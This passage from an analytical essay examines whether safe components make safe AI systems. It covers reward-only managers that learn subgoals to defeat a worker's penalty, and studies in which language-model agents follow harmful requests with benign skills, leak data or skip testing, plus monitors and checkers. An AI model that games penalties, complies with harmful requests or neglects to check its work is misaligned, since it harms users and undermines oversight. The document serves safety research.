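The Mars Polar Lander's engineers came close to discovering their error this way. In June 1998, they unfolded its legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were miswired. After correcting the wiring, they checked the sensors by pushing on the footpads and never unfolded the legs again. JPL thought that repeating the full test might have revealed the problem. The error was eventually found when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early and let go, and the engines shut down when they should have kept running.

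Listing a hazard doesn't guarantee that anyone deals with it, either. Before the landing, a team of JPL experts had identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but they were not concerned after the contractor described the software and its testing.

Designers can still guard against hazards they haven't listed individually. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* accepts that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but argues that they can prevent whole classes of accident, for example with interlocks. A mechanical interlock that locks each cold-store door while the other is open would protect the stock from any manager, including a reward-only one. Similarly, food trays shaped so that no chemical container fits them would stay free of solvent, pesticide and bottled chemicals nobody had thought of, without the robot having to remember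 anything.

### What judging whole sequences costs

With 20 skills, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences of ten, or about 10 trillion. Adding one more skill creates over 6 trillion new sequences. An engineer who tests skills separately has 20 skills to test at first, and only the new one to test after it is added.

No clever choice of tests avoids this in general. Suppose an agent's memory holds L entries, each with m possible values. Franco and Gershenson prove that a tester who can only observe what the agent does in chosen situations needs at least

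mᴸ + L − 1

observations to be right about every possible agent. For m = 20 and L = 10, that is again about 10 trillion.

Checking a combination of agents can be hard even when the tester reads their code instead of watching them. Franco and Gershenson describe a line of very simple agents, each acting like one cell of a computer's memory and passing messages to its neighbours. A tester could check any one agent almost instantly, but checking the whole line is PSPACE-complete, which means computer scientists expect no fast method to work in every case. These are worst cases, however, and a warehouse in which only a few skills affect each other should be much easier to check.

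Spera suggests doing most of the work in advance. Designers would compute a list of the smallest unsafe combinations once, which may be slow, and then quickly check each new set of capabilities against it. For the cold store, the list would contain the pair of door skills. This works well if dangerous combinations are few and small, but like the underlying model, it doesn't account for the order in which skills are used.

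Engineers could also run one manager on many missions and count the violations. This takes far less work, but the result applies only to that manager. A new manager may choose sequences the old one never tried, so the engineers would have to repeat the test, which gives up much of the benefit of reusable skills.

Software engineers can sometimes show that a whole program is safe by judging its parts separately. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that two program modules stay safe in combination if each is safe under stated conditions at its boundary. Engineers can check the two modules by different methods. Leveson objects to calling a valve safe "without information about the context", but here the boundary conditions supply that information. Programmers have an advantage, though, because they can often list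 everything that passes between two modules, whereas something nobody has listed, such as solvent on a tray, can pass from one physical skill to the next.

### What the manager would have to know

If the manager can judge each sequence as it unfolds, nobody has to check 10 trillion sequences in advance. Leveson gives four conditions for controlling any process, which translate fairly directly into requirements for a manager.

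The manager needs a goal that includes the safety rule, which a reward-only manager lacks. It needs actions that can preserve safety, such as shutting a door, washing a tray or waiting. It also needs access to the relevant facts, through sensors or reliable records, and a model of how each skill changes those facts.

The model of each skill's lasting effects is the hardest to supply, because the standard definition of a skill doesn't include them. Start and end conditions needn't mention that "open the inner door" leaves that door open until another skill shuts it, or that a half-finished wash leaves a tray contaminated. Someone would have to list these effects for every skill, or train a model to predict them. The list could be reused with other managers, because it describes only the skill.

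A separate monitor could instead keep the records and block any skill that would break a rule. The manager could then remain reward-only, but the monitor would need the same information.

In Leveson's account, many accidents happen because a controller's model of the situation is wrong. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the harbour at Zeebrugge believing the car-deck doors were shut, and the ship capsized. A manager could make the same mistake in the cold store if it recorded the inner door as shut as soon as it gave the order to close it, and the skill then timed out with the door still open.

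## Whether managers choose subgoals that defeat the worker's penalties

In the examples of the cold-store doors and the solvent tray, no skill's penalty covers the facts that lead to harm. A worker can also enter a hazard that its penalty does cover, if the manager sets a subgoal for which going round the hazard would reduce the worker's total reward more than crossing it and taking the penalty. Nothing in the training of a reward-only manager discourages such subgoals, and training will favour them if crossing saves time.

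### How a subgoal outweighs a penalty

Suppose an oil spill two cells deep stretches across the storage room from the left-hand wall, leaving a clear gap on the right. The robot is on the near side, 4 columns from the gap, and its subgoal is directly opposite on the far side. The straight path takes 4 steps and crosses 2 oily cells. The detour takes 12 steps: 4 right to the gap, 4 forward and 4 left to the subgoal.

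The worker loses 1 point for each step and β points for each oily cell, so it crosses when the detour's 8 extra steps exceed 2β. At β = 3, the total penalty is 4 + 6 = 10 for crossing and 12 for the detour, so the worker crosses. At β = 5, the penalty for crossing rises to 14, so the worker takes the detour. An engineer who tested it from this position would probably call it cautious.

Now suppose the manager first sends the robot 2 columns further from the gap, staying on the clean floor. The detour to the point directly opposite takes 6 + 4 + 6 = 16 steps, while crossing the oil still has a total of 14, counting penalties. The worker's penalty is still 5, but it now drives through the oil. It then moves 2 columns back along the far side to the original target. The whole trip takes 8 steps instead of 12.

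A manager that loses 1 unit of reward per step gets −8 for this route and −12 for the detour. If it tries both during training, its value estimate for moving left first will rise above its estimate for the detour, and it will choose that subgoal more and more often. Faster deliveries are enough to produce this preference, even if the manager has no information about the worker's penalty and no goal of defeating it.

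Safe option-critic has the same weakness in principle, because its manager still optimizes the ordinary reward. But a manager with four skills has fewer ways to set up a crossing than one that can choose any point on the floor as a subgoal.

The worker crosses the spill whenever it is more than β columns from the gap, so raising β moves the crossings farther from the gap. At β = 10, a robot that starts 6 columns away takes a 16-step detour if the manager sends it straight to the target. But the manager can move it to column 11, let it cross there and bring it back in a total of 14 steps. The penalty is certain to work only if β is at least as large as the number of columns the spill covers.

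Whether the worker crosses the oil also depends on the form of its reward. Many workers lose reward at every step in proportion to their distance from the subgoal, instead of losing 1 per step. Suppose the spill has no gap, the subgoal is 4 cells ahead, and the manager replaces it after 20 steps. A robot that stops at the edge of the oil, 3 cells short of the subgoal, loses about 3 × 20 = 60. A robot that drives straight there loses 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, plus the penalty for two oily cells. The worker will therefore cross unless β is more than 27. If the manager puts the subgoal 4 cells further on, the threshold rises to 56 for the same spill.

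### What a hard constraint changes

A worker that can never enter an oily cell would take the 16-step detour from the second position. Moving left first would then make the whole trip 20 steps instead of 12, so training would discourage it. If the spill had no gap, the worker would stop at the edge until the manager replaced the subgoal, and the manager would lose those 20 steps. A manager rewarded only for speed would therefore learn to stop choosing that subgoal, even without a safety term.

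So when the worker has a hard constraint, the manager gains nothing by choosing an unsafe subgoal, at least for the hazards that the constraint covers. Malik (2026) proposes such a design for electricity networks in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. A shield below the manager enforces the safety limits while the system runs, instead of relying on a learned objective to enforce them.

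An adjustable penalty falls between the two. If the worker keeps training alongside the manager, frequent crossings raise β until crossing stops being worthwhile. But if engineers freeze the worker and reuse it under a new manager, β stays at a value that suited the old manager's subgoals.

### Safety terms at both levels

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, describes ITES, a method that gives both the manager and the worker a safety term. The manager sets a new subgoal every 10 or 20 steps, depending on the task, and the worker's reward is the negative of its distance from that subgoal. The designer sets a limit, d, on the average number of steps per episode spent in hazardous states.

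The manager's safety term comes from a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that a proposed subgoal g is in a safe place, given the current state s. In the first version of the method, the manager's training minimised

−Q(s, g) + (a charge for subgoals out of reach) − w · P(g is safe | s)

where Q is the expected task reward and w is a fixed weight. The charge for distance discourages subgoals that the worker can't reach before the manager sets the next one.

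The worker's term covers the states it passes through on the way to a subgoal. A second network, the world model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. The program picks a random number of steps n, simulates the worker's next n actions in the world model, and uses the classifier to estimate the probability that the resulting state is safe. Training rewards the worker when this probability is high.

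Checking one random step gives the right answer on average for all the steps the program might have picked. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the penalties for every simulated step, but training became less stable and the worker less safe. They blame errors that accumulated over long simulations, and gradients (the signals used to update the network) that became too large.

The worker's safety term is a probability multiplied by a weight, which was 6 in the maze tasks below, so it can change the worker's objective by at most 6. Being one unit closer to the subgoal for 20 steps improves that objective by about 13 after discounting at the rate ITES uses. The reward for approaching a badly placed subgoal could therefore outweigh the safety term, although how easily depends on how fast the robot moves.

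These weights also need a lot of adjustment. For a set of simpler navigation tasks, Gorbov and colleagues reduced the worker's weight from 6 to 0.001 and the manager's from 800 to 10.

### Subgoals behind obstacles

The first version of the manager had a safety term that covered only the subgoal itself. Gorbov and colleagues found that the manager could still learn to put subgoals in safe places that the worker could not feasibly reach, such as behind an obstacle, so the worker had to find a long way round.

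They responded by adding an estimate of long-run cost. If C(s, g) is the expected cost from now until the end of the episode when the manager chooses subgoal g, then

C(s, g) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k + γC(s′, g′)]

where c₁ to c_k are the costs of the steps before the next subgoal, s′ is the state at that point, and g′ is the next subgoal. The manager's training now also minimises λC(s, g), where λ is an adjustable penalty with d as its threshold.

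In the oil example, the classifier would approve both of the manager's subgoals because both are on clean floor. The long-run estimate would include the crossing, adding 2 to the cost of the second subgoal and slightly less than 2 to the cost of the first, since moving left leads to the crossing one decision later. The manager therefore has a reason to avoid the preparatory move as well as the crossing.

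But λ rises only if the estimated total exceeds the limit. With a limit of 25, which ITES used in two of its tasks, the robot could cross the oil 12 times per episode without raising λ. The long-run term stops the manager from exceeding the limit, but the manager can still send the robot through the oil while the total stays below it.

### Results against the cost limits

The main tests used a four-legged "ant" robot in two mazes and a robot arm that pushes an object to a target. In the mazes, each step too close to a wall incurred a penalty of 1, and an episode lasted up to 500 steps. In the pushing task, each step with the object in a hazardous area incurred a penalty of 1, and an episode lasted 100 steps. The table compares ITES with the most successful method without a manager. The results are averages over five training runs.

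| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success | ITES: cost | Best method without a manager: success | Its cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 5% | 154 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 5% | 54.7 |

Several methods without a manager had lower costs than ITES, mostly because their robots hardly moved. One had an average cost of 6.8 in the C-shaped maze and never reached the goal. ITES was much better at completing the task while keeping its average cost below the limit.

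An agent can stay below the limit and still be exposed to hazards for many steps. A cost of 183 in the W-shaped maze means the ant spent 183 steps too close to a wall, more than a third of the longest possible episode.

Some runs may also have broken the limit even though the average cost stayed below it. Gorbov and colleagues write that ITES consistently met its budget across training runs, but they report an average cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 in the C-shaped maze. If ±17.3 is the standard deviation across the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five numbers between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 can't have a standard deviation above 14. In the abstract of the journal version, they claim only that mean costs stayed below the budgets.

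Gorbov and colleagues also compared ITES with two other hierarchies, one with no safety terms and one with an adjustable cost penalty for the manager but no safety term for the worker. All three succeeded about equally often in the C-shaped maze, and ITES reduced cost violations by 42%. This suggests that the safety terms did not noticeably interfere with the task, at least in this maze.

In the pushing task, ITES succeeded more often than the hierarchy without safety terms. Gorbov and colleagues think the safety cost also gave the robot useful guidance about the task. If so, a manager's reward and its safety cost don't always conflict.

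### Safety at one level only

Gorbov and colleagues ran the closest available comparison to a cautious worker under a reward-only manager. In the C-shaped maze, they trained one version with safety terms only for the worker and another with safety terms only for the manager. They plotted and described the results but gave no final cost figures.

According to that description, safety terms for the manager substantially reduced costs, and adding one for the worker reduced them further. Without the worker's term, costs also varied more, because the ant could break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal.

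This is evidence against relying on the worker alone, but it doesn't show that the manager learned to defeat the worker's penalty as in the oil example. The hazardous zone in this maze runs along the walls, and the quickest way round a corner passes close to one. A manager without safety terms may instead have put subgoals inside the zone, where even a cautious worker must either incur the penalty or fail to reach the subgoal. The graphs show costs but don't show how often the manager chose each kind of subgoal.

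The manager and worker also trained together in every version. A worker trained under a reward-only manager may behave differently from one trained under a cautious manager, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the manager's choices.

In a second comparison, Gorbov and colleagues removed the manager and trained a single policy that used the world model to check for hazards. On a task with circular hazard zones scattered across an open floor, this policy was much less safe than ITES. The single policy could check only 10 steps ahead, because the world model's predictions became unreliable beyond that. ITES could use the same horizon because its subgoals were also about 10 steps away.

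A manager can make a worker's caution more effective by setting subgoals that keep the relevant hazards within the worker's view. In the oil example, the manager could set the first subgoal in the gap. The worker would then have no reason to enter the oil, even if the penalty for doing so were very small.

Gorbov and Panov found a similar benefit with a related method, SG-Safe, which also pairs one policy that sets subgoals with another that follows them safely. In a simulated driving task, SG-Safe succeeded 90% of the time and had a collision rate of 3%. The best single-policy method succeeded at most 36% of the time. A planner with complete information about the environment was even less safe, with a success rate of 34% and a collision rate of 51%.

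Gorbov and colleagues also tested ITES with and without the long-run cost estimate, their remedy for subgoals behind obstacles. However, they ran this test on the open floor, where the robot can easily go round a hazard. A maze with long detours would have tested the remedy better.

### Charging the manager for interventions

An earlier method, Safe HIRO, gives the manager a different safety signal. Schmoeller da Roza, Rasheed and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, added a safety layer that modifies the worker's actions. According to Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the layer replaces risky actions with safe ones, and training rewards the manager for achieving the task with as few replacements as possible.

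In the oil example, the layer would stop the robot at the edge of the spill, so the manager could not gain by choosing a subgoal that rewards the worker for crossing. The manager would also lose reward each time the layer stopped the robot, so it would learn to choose a different subgoal before any harm occurred.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out that the layer looks only one step ahead and depends on a learned prediction of the next step's cost, whose reliability is hard to assess.

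For example, the warehouse robot needs 3 clear cells to stop from a speed of 3, as it did at the doorway. If it has 4 and doesn't brake, it will have only 1 left after the next step. A layer that checks only that step for collisions would allow this, and would detect the collision only when the robot can no longer stop in time.

The manager could partly compensate for this. If the layer intervenes just before the crash, the manager loses reward for the subgoal that led there, and its value estimates can spread that loss back to earlier decisions. It might learn to avoid the subgoal, but only after enough failures. If the cost prediction misses a hazard, the layer never intervenes and the manager learns nothing from the hazard.

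In simulation, Safe HIRO kept more of its task performance than a single policy with constraints while staying in a safe region. Gorbov and colleagues later compared it with ITES on a driving task where the car should go as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit or crossing a boundary. Safe HIRO had a reward of 216, against 750 for ITES, but scored better on the task's safety measure, which favors extra caution because it is based on speed and distance from the walls. Neither method entered the dangerous zone. Safe HIRO could not train on a version of the task that marked states only as safe or unsafe, because its safety layer needs a measure of danger that changes smoothly.

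*Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023), a later paper from the same group, separates planning from control and leaves the constraints to the worker, where subgoals might defeat them. In simulations, the system respected its constraints and kept its performance, even where prioritising safety made a single policy worse at the task.

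This result is evidence in favour of cautious workers, since a manager that reliably defeated their constraints would have produced violations. But the comparison was with a single policy, not a hierarchy whose manager also had a safety term. The result is also weak evidence about other tasks, where unsafe subgoals might save much more time.

### Exploitation or poor learning

A manager might choose a bad subgoal because it earns more reward, as in the oil example, or because the manager has not yet learned what the worker can do. The second cause seems more likely for the subgoals behind obstacles in the ITES experiments, because Gorbov and colleagues describe them as infeasible for the worker, and a subgoal the worker fails to reach usually earns the manager less.

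*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, by Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, describes a similar problem in planning agents that use learned models to generate target states. Errors in these models produce targets that the agent can't reach, and pursuing them can lead to what the researchers call delusional behaviour. To address this, they train an evaluator alongside the agent to reject infeasible targets.

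Errors like these could arise in ITES in several ways. After the initial 30,000 random steps in the C-shaped maze, its classifier recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become reasonably accurate. The ant's own observations also contained no information about obstacles. Under those conditions, a manager could easily misjudge a route even if it earned no reward for doing so.

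The distinction affects which fix would work. An evaluator that rejects unreachable subgoals would help with poor learning but not in the oil example, because there the worker reaches the far side quickly and reliably by driving through the oil. Such an evaluator might even rate that subgoal above one that requires a long detour.

Both explanations can also be true at different times. A badly trained manager might send the robot left by accident, and training might then make that choice more likely because the delivery was faster. So a few odd subgoals early in training don't show which explanation is right. Tracking whether the manager chooses them more or less often as it improves would be more informative.

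The crowd-preference experiments give a small hint of exploitation, because reward rose and safety worsened somewhat when Lin and Brown loosened the limits on the inputs their reward-only manager could give its skills. But the skills may also have been less reliable on unusual inputs, which would be a failure of learning.

### An experiment with frozen workers

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training a cautious worker, freezing it, and then training different managers on top of it. The oil spill could be the first environment. Engineers would train the worker on every combination of start and subgoal, so that any crossing of the spill reflected its penalty rather than unfamiliarity with the task. They would train workers with several values of β and, for comparison, one with a hard constraint.

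A grid of 200 cells has 200 × 199 = 39,800 pairs of different starting cells and subgoals. If the frozen worker's movements were predictable, a program could run it once on each pair and record where it crosses the oil. The researchers would then know which subgoals defeat the penalty before they trained a manager.

The researchers would next train some managers on reward alone and others with a penalty for each oily cell. A manager that picks subgoals at random would show how often crossings happen by chance. For each manager, they would record the crossings, the reward from each route and how both changed during training.

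Suppose the manager loses w for each step and λ for each oily cell. The total penalty is 8w + 2λ for the route through the oil and 12w for the detour. A reward-only manager has λ = 0, so it does better by crossing the oil for any positive w. A manager with an oil penalty does better by crossing only when 4w > 2λ. If λ = 5, it should switch from the detour to the oil once w exceeds 2.5. Rewarding speed more by raising w therefore mainly tests whether the manager's own oil penalty is large enough to keep it out of the oil, since a fixed penalty can be outweighed at the manager's level too.

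| Measurement | If managers exploit the penalty | If the cause is poor learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossings by a reward-only manager as training continues | Become more common | Become less common |
| Reward from the subgoals that cause crossings | Higher than from the detour | No higher than from the detour |
| Crossings by a manager with λ = 5 as w rises | Begin at about w = 2.5 | Show no clear change at 2.5 |
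| Preparatory moves to the left when the worker has a hard constraint | Disappear, because they waste time | Continue until the manager learns the layout |

The test can detect exploitation only if the layout lets the manager gain from making the worker cross the oil, so it would help to repeat the experiment with the gap in different places. If the robot starts 2 columns from the gap and β is 5, the detour takes 8 steps, while moving far enough left to make the worker cross would take 12 in total. A manager that exploits the penalty should take the detour in that case and cross the oil when the robot starts 4 columns from the gap. A manager that is merely confused has no reason to follow that pattern.

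Freezing the worker is essential, because a worker that kept training could change its behaviour in response to each manager. ITES trains both levels together, so its experiments can't separate the manager's effect from the worker's. Lin and Brown came closer by training a reward-only manager on existing skills, but they did not train a second manager with a cost term on the same skills and then increase the reward for unsafe shortcuts.

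## What language-model agents show about combining harmless skills

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly picks an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, and reads the result before picking the next. Many agents divide their work much as a manager and its workers do. One copy of a model plans the task, looks up written skills that might help, or hands subtasks to other agents. Each skill or subtask may look harmless. Researchers tested several of these arrangements in 2026, and their results are relevant to all three views of whether safe parts are enough.

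### Skills made of words

A written skill is a short document. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each skill has a title, a sentence on when to apply it, a few numbered steps and a way to check that the job was done. The sentence on when to apply the skill resembles a start condition, and the final check resembles an end condition. One skill, for a simulated household robot, explains how to find an object and slice it. It applies to any object the robot has to locate first.

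A trained option has a fixed policy, so an engineer can run it from many starting states and count the collisions. A written skill takes effect only when a model reads it, and the same text can lead to different actions with a different model or request. People who call such a skill safe usually mean only that it describes a legitimate job and contains no harmful instructions.

The agent's caution also has a different source. It relies on the model's trained ability to recognise and decline harmful work, rather than on a penalty subtracted from a reward as it works. A manager can't outweigh that judgement by simple arithmetic, as it could when it sent the robot through the oil spill. But a worker can judge only what it sees, which is often little more than its own subtask, just as an option can use only the history since it started.

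### A harmless skill and a harmful request

Zhang and colleagues tested five fairly small language models on three benchmarks covering household tasks, online services and general computer use. The benchmarks contained 316 pairs of related requests, one harmless and one harmful. Each model attempted the requests without skills and then with the three most relevant skills from a library. The tools, permissions and starting situation were the same both times. Another model had written the skills from successful runs on other, harmless requests.

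The researchers measured how often the agent completed harmless requests and how often, on harmful requests, it took at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules. Giving the agent skills raised both figures by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The share of unsafe runs went from about 43% to 53%, with an increase for every model on every benchmark. Skills written by experts had a similar effect.

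In one example, a user asked the agent to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the agent recognised the danger and refused. With skills, it noted the risk but still put the phone in the microwave and switched it on.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the same requests with and without skills. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. Some runs would change by chance, but if the skills had no effect, about as many should change in each direction. The totals match the results for one model, Qwen3-30B, so the exact proportions may not hold for the others. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so a count of completed harmful tasks would have missed them.

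A longer prompt might distract a model from its safety training, whatever the prompt contains. To test this, the researchers replaced the relevant skills with random skills from the same library, or with unrelated text of the same length. On harmful requests, the average share of unsafe runs was 53.4% with relevant skills, 43.4% with random skills and 39.1% with unrelated text. Random skills made almost no difference compared with having no skills, so the increase came from instructions that fitted the request.

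Further tests on Qwen3-30B suggested that the numbered steps in the skills contributed to the unsafe runs. Removing the steps while keeping the rest of each skill cut the share of unsafe runs by 8 to 19 percentage points. Removing the description while keeping the steps had mixed effects.

Improving the skills made the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues had a model edit the libraries for 100 rounds, and kept an edit only if it helped with harmless tasks. Performance on those tasks rose by an average of 9.6 points, but the share of unsafe runs on harmful requests rose by 4.9 points. The better instructions also worked better for harmful purposes, even though nothing in the editing process rewarded unsafe actions. The reward-only manager in the oil example, by contrast, gained from each crossing.

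The study shows that a harmless skill can still be put to harmful use. It doesn't show that putting harmless skills in sequence is enough to cause harm, because all the unsafe runs began with a harmful request. If a "safe" skill is one with harmless text, this is strong evidence against the optimistic view, at least for models of this size. It doesn't count against the stricter claim about skills that act safely from every state, because a skill that will slice any object was never safe in that sense. A designer who holds the guarded view could reply that the start condition should have covered the request's purpose.

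Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tested the effect of combinations by keeping a harmful request fixed and changing only which skills the agent had installed. Compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the request and the model mattered more than the pair of skills. This fits the result for random skills better than the result for relevant ones, and is another reason not to attribute compliance to the combination itself.

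### Checking actions before they happen

Zhang and colleagues then added a checker, a separate call to a language model that reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. The checker saw the original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the proposed action, but not the skills. If it blocked an action, the run ended. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action. The figures without the checker match those for Qwen3-30B.

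| Benchmark | No skills | Skills | No skills, with checking | Skills, with checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks | 71.3% | 86.7% | 38.7% | 44.0% |
| Online services | 22.8% | 30.7% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Computer use | 53.8% | 66.2% | 16.9% | 20.0% |

Checking reduced both the overall risk and the extra risk from skills. It also blocked some legitimate work, which lowered the performance of agents with skills on harmless tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points. These agents still did slightly better than agents with neither skills nor checking.

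The checker reviewed one action at a time, but it could also see the request and much of the history. Its success therefore moderately supports the view that safety depends on the whole sequence. The researchers did not test a checker that saw only the proposed action, so it is unclear how much the extra context helped. The 44% that remained on household tasks also shows that context does not guarantee good judgement.

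### Context lost in small subtasks

When an agent delegates, the planner decides how much of the task to describe at once. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice affects the planner's own ability to recognise danger. In their tasks, the user's instruction looks innocent, but the danger lies in the surroundings or the outcome. For example, a user may ask for help with an email that turns out to be a scam.

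Ding and colleagues used GPT-5 as the planner and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to operate the computer. They gave the pair 80 tasks, allowed up to 20 actions per task, and varied the maximum number of actions per subtask. The planner refused 5 of the 80 tasks when the maximum was two actions, 5 when it was five, and 7 when it was ten. It refused 15 when it had to hand over the whole task as one subtask.

This is surprising because the planner with the smallest subtasks had up to ten turns to notice a problem, while the planner with one large subtask had a single turn. Ding and colleagues explain that writing one large subtask requires the planner to set out the full workflow, which makes the risk visible. A short instruction to type a name into a box reveals very little. The worker refused only one or two tasks at any subtask size.

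The counts are small, and most of the increase came at the largest size. The researchers also chose tasks that had ended badly in at least one of three earlier runs, so 15 in 80 is not an estimate of how often a planner notices danger in general. Counting only refusals also understates the planner's caution, because with larger subtasks it sometimes rewrote a dangerous step as a safe one or stopped before an irreversible action.

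Still, the tasks and models were the same, and only the division of the work changed. This moderately supports the third view, because the planner's verdict depended on how much of the sequence it had to consider together. In a related test, Ding and colleagues gave a model the list of subtasks and asked it to work out what the user wanted. The reconstructed request usually lacked the context that had made the danger recognisable. A later check on the subtasks alone would have the same problem.

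Safety instructions can get lost in the same way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that wrote software or business proposals. When a manager split up the work, any limits it had not written into a subtask tended to disappear. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift" and proposes attaching the limits to every subtask as a record that agents pass on and check before critical actions.

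But the loss is not inevitable. When Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between teams and single agents nearly closed in two of three settings and stayed the same in the third. Delegation can also help if the manager is cautious. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that delegation increased harm with several models but reduced it from 20.4% to 4.1% of tasks with one model whose planner refused most harmful requests.

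### Ordinary requests that end in a leak

The microwave example doesn't show whether harmless steps can add up to harm when the request is also harmless. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies this case. It defines safety drift as a run in which every action looks safe in its immediate context but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to someone outside the company. This definition applies the idea of safety as a set of permitted trajectories to office work.

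Researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, most of them several times, and classified 186 of the 357 runs (52%) as violations. The rate depended heavily on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Runs | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

A run counted as a violation once the agent had both accessed sensitive data and taken an irreversible action over the network. The classification used a record of the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, but mostly didn't account for what the agent sent. An agent that removed every private detail before emailing a summary could still count as having leaked data, so 52% is probably too high. The rate of 100 out of 100 for communication tasks is especially suspect.

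It is also unclear how many of the 186 runs fit the definition, because the researchers did not establish that every step in them looked safe. The best evidence comes from a test in which a language model judged each step with no memory of the others. It flagged 20 of 38 violating runs but also 13 of 34 safe ones, so it was a poor judge of single steps. Some of the 18 violating runs it missed may have contained a step that a better judge would have caught.

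These results support the third view more directly than the benign-skills study does, because the requests were ordinary and the danger came from the order of events. However, they are weak evidence of how often this happens. They are also compatible with the guarded view, since a rule against sending data outside after reading a confidential file would work as a start condition for the email tool, provided the agent kept a record of having read the file.

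### Teams that check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why a team of agents can act less safely than one agent using the same model. In the main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

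A single agent built the whole program, while in the team a project manager divided the work into eight parts for eight coders. All the agents in a run used the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

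The researchers had a language model read the transcripts to look for what went wrong. With Mythos Preview, the teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they discovered it. Across all five models, the single agent's detection rate for sepsis was on average 24 percentage points higher than the teams'. After the researchers accounted for whether the agents tested the program, discovered the problem and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

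Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part, which is often sensible but left nobody checking the whole. The manager had the safety goal from the start, so it was not reward-only. Giving a manager a safety goal is therefore not enough if nobody is responsible for testing the result.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document stating what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one coder responsible for testing the finished program, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with both measures caught 32 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams, which put them slightly ahead of single agents. The document alone added 15 points. It did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Group chats and reviews of each other's work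 did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

A second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, gave less clear results. Teams did worse than single agents with every model, by 3 to 17 points. The document and the safety lead together closed about two-thirds of the average gap. But differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore explain much of the gap on the first task but little of it on this one.

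The sepsis result is good evidence that the system should be tested as a whole, because the main failure became visible only when an agent ran the complete program. It less clearly shows safe parts becoming unsafe together, because the coders' parts had no separate safety scores and a team's lower score partly reflected a different compromise between lives and cost. All five models also came from one developer, Anthropic.

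### Conditions on the parts and a check on the whole

The most direct test of the guarded view used language-model agents in customer service and office work. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose plans are made of smaller plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking or paying a refund. Each smaller plan has conditions that must hold before it starts and conditions that it guarantees when it ends. Before the agent acts, a program tries to prove that the combined plan obeys every written rule. One rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger has not yet flown.

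The agent can depart from the plan, so the system also has a monitor. It adds each proposed action to the record of what the agent has done so far and blocks the action if the longer record would break a rule. He et al. added these components one at a time on 50 airline tasks and counted the violations.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single plan, with no proof | 13 | 27 |
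| Adding proof | 10 | 24 |
| Adding smaller plans with conditions | 12 | 22 |
| Adding the monitor | 0 | 0 |

The conditions on the parts made little difference to safety by themselves. This is weaker evidence against the guarded view than it appears, because the guarantee applies only if the agent follows the plan, and these agents could deviate from it. The smaller plans made proof easier. In a separate comparison, the system proved 65 of 68 plans when it used smaller plans and 38 of 60 when it didn't.

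With the monitor, the full system had no violations on 207 tasks with four models. This is less surprising because the monitor enforced the same written rules that the researchers used to count violations. While auditing the results, the researchers had to correct some rules and add missing ones, so unlisted hazards remain a problem here too.

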